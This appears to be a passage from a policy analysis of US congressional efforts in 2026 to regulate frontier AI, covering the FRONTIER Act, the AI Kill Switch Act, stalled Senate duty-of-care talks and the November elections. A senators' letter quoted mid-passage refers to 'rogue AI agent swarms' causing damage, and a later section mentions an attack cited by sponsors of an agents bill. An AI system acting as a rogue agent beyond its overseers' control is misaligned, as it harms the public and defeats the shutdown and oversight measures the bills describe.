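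The first was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would require audits and assessments that depend on a developer's revenue and resources. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license independent organizations to carry out the assessments. The 2023 framework would instead have licensed the developers.

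The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring note that this power would extend to developing a model and using it internally. Romney's bill would have let a company keep using a banned model internally. But the secretary would have to find such a risk before acting under the FRONTIER Act, a much higher bar than the unacceptable risk to national security that Romney's bill required.

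The second bill was the AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican (not the Moran in Romney's group). It would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Like a licence, a kill switch would have no effect on weights that a developer had already published.

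Concern rose again in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and other industry leaders agreed. Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax".

Hawley and Blumenthal used the moment to ask congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the damage such systems could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." But House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not smother American innovation, and he let the House leave for a six-week recess without acting on AI.

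### The talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

The Senate talks were more surprising because Thune, now the majority leader, and Klobuchar, both sponsors of the 2023 certification bill, were negotiating with Cruz. In 2024, Cruz had tried to replace the AISI bill with a ten-year moratorium on anything like Biden's order.

Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reposted Reuters story, gives the main terms. Developers would have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that they were meeting it and send government auditors to test their models. The negotiators were also discussing how the government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, a decision the company could challenge in federal court. In return, states would lose the power to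 enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

This was a major change from Thune's earlier bill, which would have let a developer release a chatbot of any size without safety testing. It was a smaller change for Cruz than it looks. He had tried to override state laws in 2025 and lost 99 to 1, and now he could get part of what he wanted by accepting federal rules. House Republicans could have offered Biden a similar trade in 2024.

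On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. They didn't, and by 29 September the talks were at a standstill, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz expressed frustration, saying there was still no bipartisan agreement on the text, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

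In September 2026 the Senate majority leader and the chair of the relevant committee were writing the bill themselves, so supporters couldn't blame leaders for not giving it time, as they could in 2024. The negotiators seem to have disagreed about what the bill should contain. State laws were probably one point of disagreement, since National Law Review reports that Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Trump had also suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules, which gave both sides less reason to compromise.

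Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had asked Altman for specific rules in 2023, planned to ask for unanimous consent on a bill requiring a kill switch that the companies would control. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably in the lame-duck session too. Any senator could block his request, as Cruz had done with Hawley's liability bill.

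### What was pending in December?

By early December the main proposals stood as follows. All the bills would expire in January.

| Proposal | Leading members | Main provisions | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department | Referred to committee in September 2025; sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
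| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan | Audits, incident reports and emergency suspensions | 11 cosponsors by 18 November; Trahan was rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | A way to shut down advanced systems, on government orders if necessary | Introduced on 23 July; Lieu planned to keep pushing it |
| Senate compromise | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Duty of care, government testing and limits on state laws | No agreed text by 29 September |
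| AI Systems Transparency Act | Chris Coons (D), Katie Britt (R) | Disclosure rules enforced by the FTC | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |

The FRONTIER Act had gained several cosponsors since July, but its two authors, Trahan and Obernolte, increasingly disagreed. Lau and colleagues describe a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

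The outgoing Congress had three weeks left after Thanksgiving, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Colorado congressional members make a last push in lame duck session* (2026), with the defence bill unfinished and government funding due to run out on 11 December. The AI measures most likely to get into the defence bill were limits on selling advanced chips to China, which both Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, supported adding. As in 2024, Republicans were more willing to support controlling exports than supervising American developers.

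Congress could still pass a large and controversial bill. On 1 December the House approved a nearly 500-page overhaul of federal permits for energy and infrastructure by 249 votes to 176, as HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026) reports. The Senate had passed it 62 to 33 in November, only about two months after senators introduced it. Neither margin was large enough to override a veto, but Trump had promised to sign the bill. A frontier AI bill with the same votes would have failed if he had vetoed it.

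### The elections and a new committee

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, in which AI and data centres were an issue for many voters. According to Lau and colleagues, the party won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. If Democrats stayed united, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, compared with nine in 2023. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans if every member voted.

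Finding four senators looked possible, since at least seven Republicans had backed some kind of AI safety proposal by the end of 2026, but they hadn't all backed the same one. Democrats were divided too. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes one House Democrat who wanted a pause on advanced AI on the first day. Others preferred NIST standards or bank-style federal charters for AI companies.

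The new majority was likely to include some experienced supporters of AI regulation. Maria Cantwell, who had sponsored the AISI bill, was in line to chair the Commerce Committee again. The standards in her 2024 bill were voluntary, but in her new framework she called for enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Scott Wiener, who had written California's SB 1047, was joining the House.

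Democrats disagreed about whether AI needed its own committee. Solender reports that Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee to House leaders. Jeffries, who was due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint committee with the House. He challenged Schumer for the party leadership and lost on 1 December. Schumer had not said what he thought of a joint committee.

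The chairs had an obvious interest in keeping their power, but it isn't clear that a new committee would solve the problem. If it had the power to report bills to the floor, a comprehensive AI bill might not have to go through several committees. Without that power it could only investigate and recommend, which Schumer's working group and the House task force had already done. Meanwhile, in November, more than two dozen House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that can't mark up bills. Its chairs were Don Beyer, Nathaniel Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat.

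### Old coalition or new alarm?

Quite a few people from the 2023 coalition were also among the supporters in 2026, and most of them wanted stronger rules than before. This overlap is consistent with the later support having grown out of the earlier coalition.

| Member | In 2023 and 2024 | In 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Licensing framework | Compulsory testing bill, without a licence |
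| Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Certification, mainly for companies using AI | Talks on government testing of developers |
| Cantwell (D) | Voluntary standards | Framework with enforceable standards |
| Blackburn (R) | Voluntary standards | Cosponsor of the compulsory testing bill |
| Obernolte (R) | Voluntary standards | Audits and emergency suspensions |
| Lieu (D) | Voluntary standards | Kill switch |
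| Beyer (D) | Disclosure by developers | Co-chair of an AI safety caucus |
| Cruz (R) | Opposed AISI and Biden's order | Talks with Thune and Klobuchar |

Many of the names were also new. WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* lists Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, alongside Coons and Britt. Schatz also joined Mark Warner and Andy Kim, both Democrats, on an AI risk management and security bill, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. With Sanders, Kennedy and those in the table, that makes 15 senators. Only six of them had sponsored one of the main Senate bills of 2023 and 2024 or the licensing framework. The other nine include Cruz, who had been on the opposite side.

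This count is rough because it leaves out liability bills, treats a negotiator as a sponsor, and may miss cosponsors who joined later. Coons and Kennedy also count as "new", although both had already shown interest in AI by questioning Altman in May 2023. Still, the two lists of Republicans overlap little. Of the six Republican senators who sponsored bills with new duties for AI companies in 2023 and 2024, only Thune is among the 15.

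The dates suggest that the incidents of 2026 had a large effect. S. 2938 gained only one new cosponsor in its first nine months. Between July and September 2026, members of both parties introduced two frontier bills in the House, announced a third on AI agents and came close to one in the Senate. According to WLRN, the sponsors of the bill on agents cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. Solender writes that the warnings in September gave "new life" to existing proposals, and that the two parties most often work together during crises.

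Still, members had drafted some of these proposals before the attack became known. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as drawn from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. Crowell & Moring date the FRONTIER Act to June. Obernolte had probably moved from voluntary standards to binding ones before the attack gave him a stronger argument for them. Hawley had supported binding rules since 2023 and Blackburn since March 2026, so the attack can't explain their support either.
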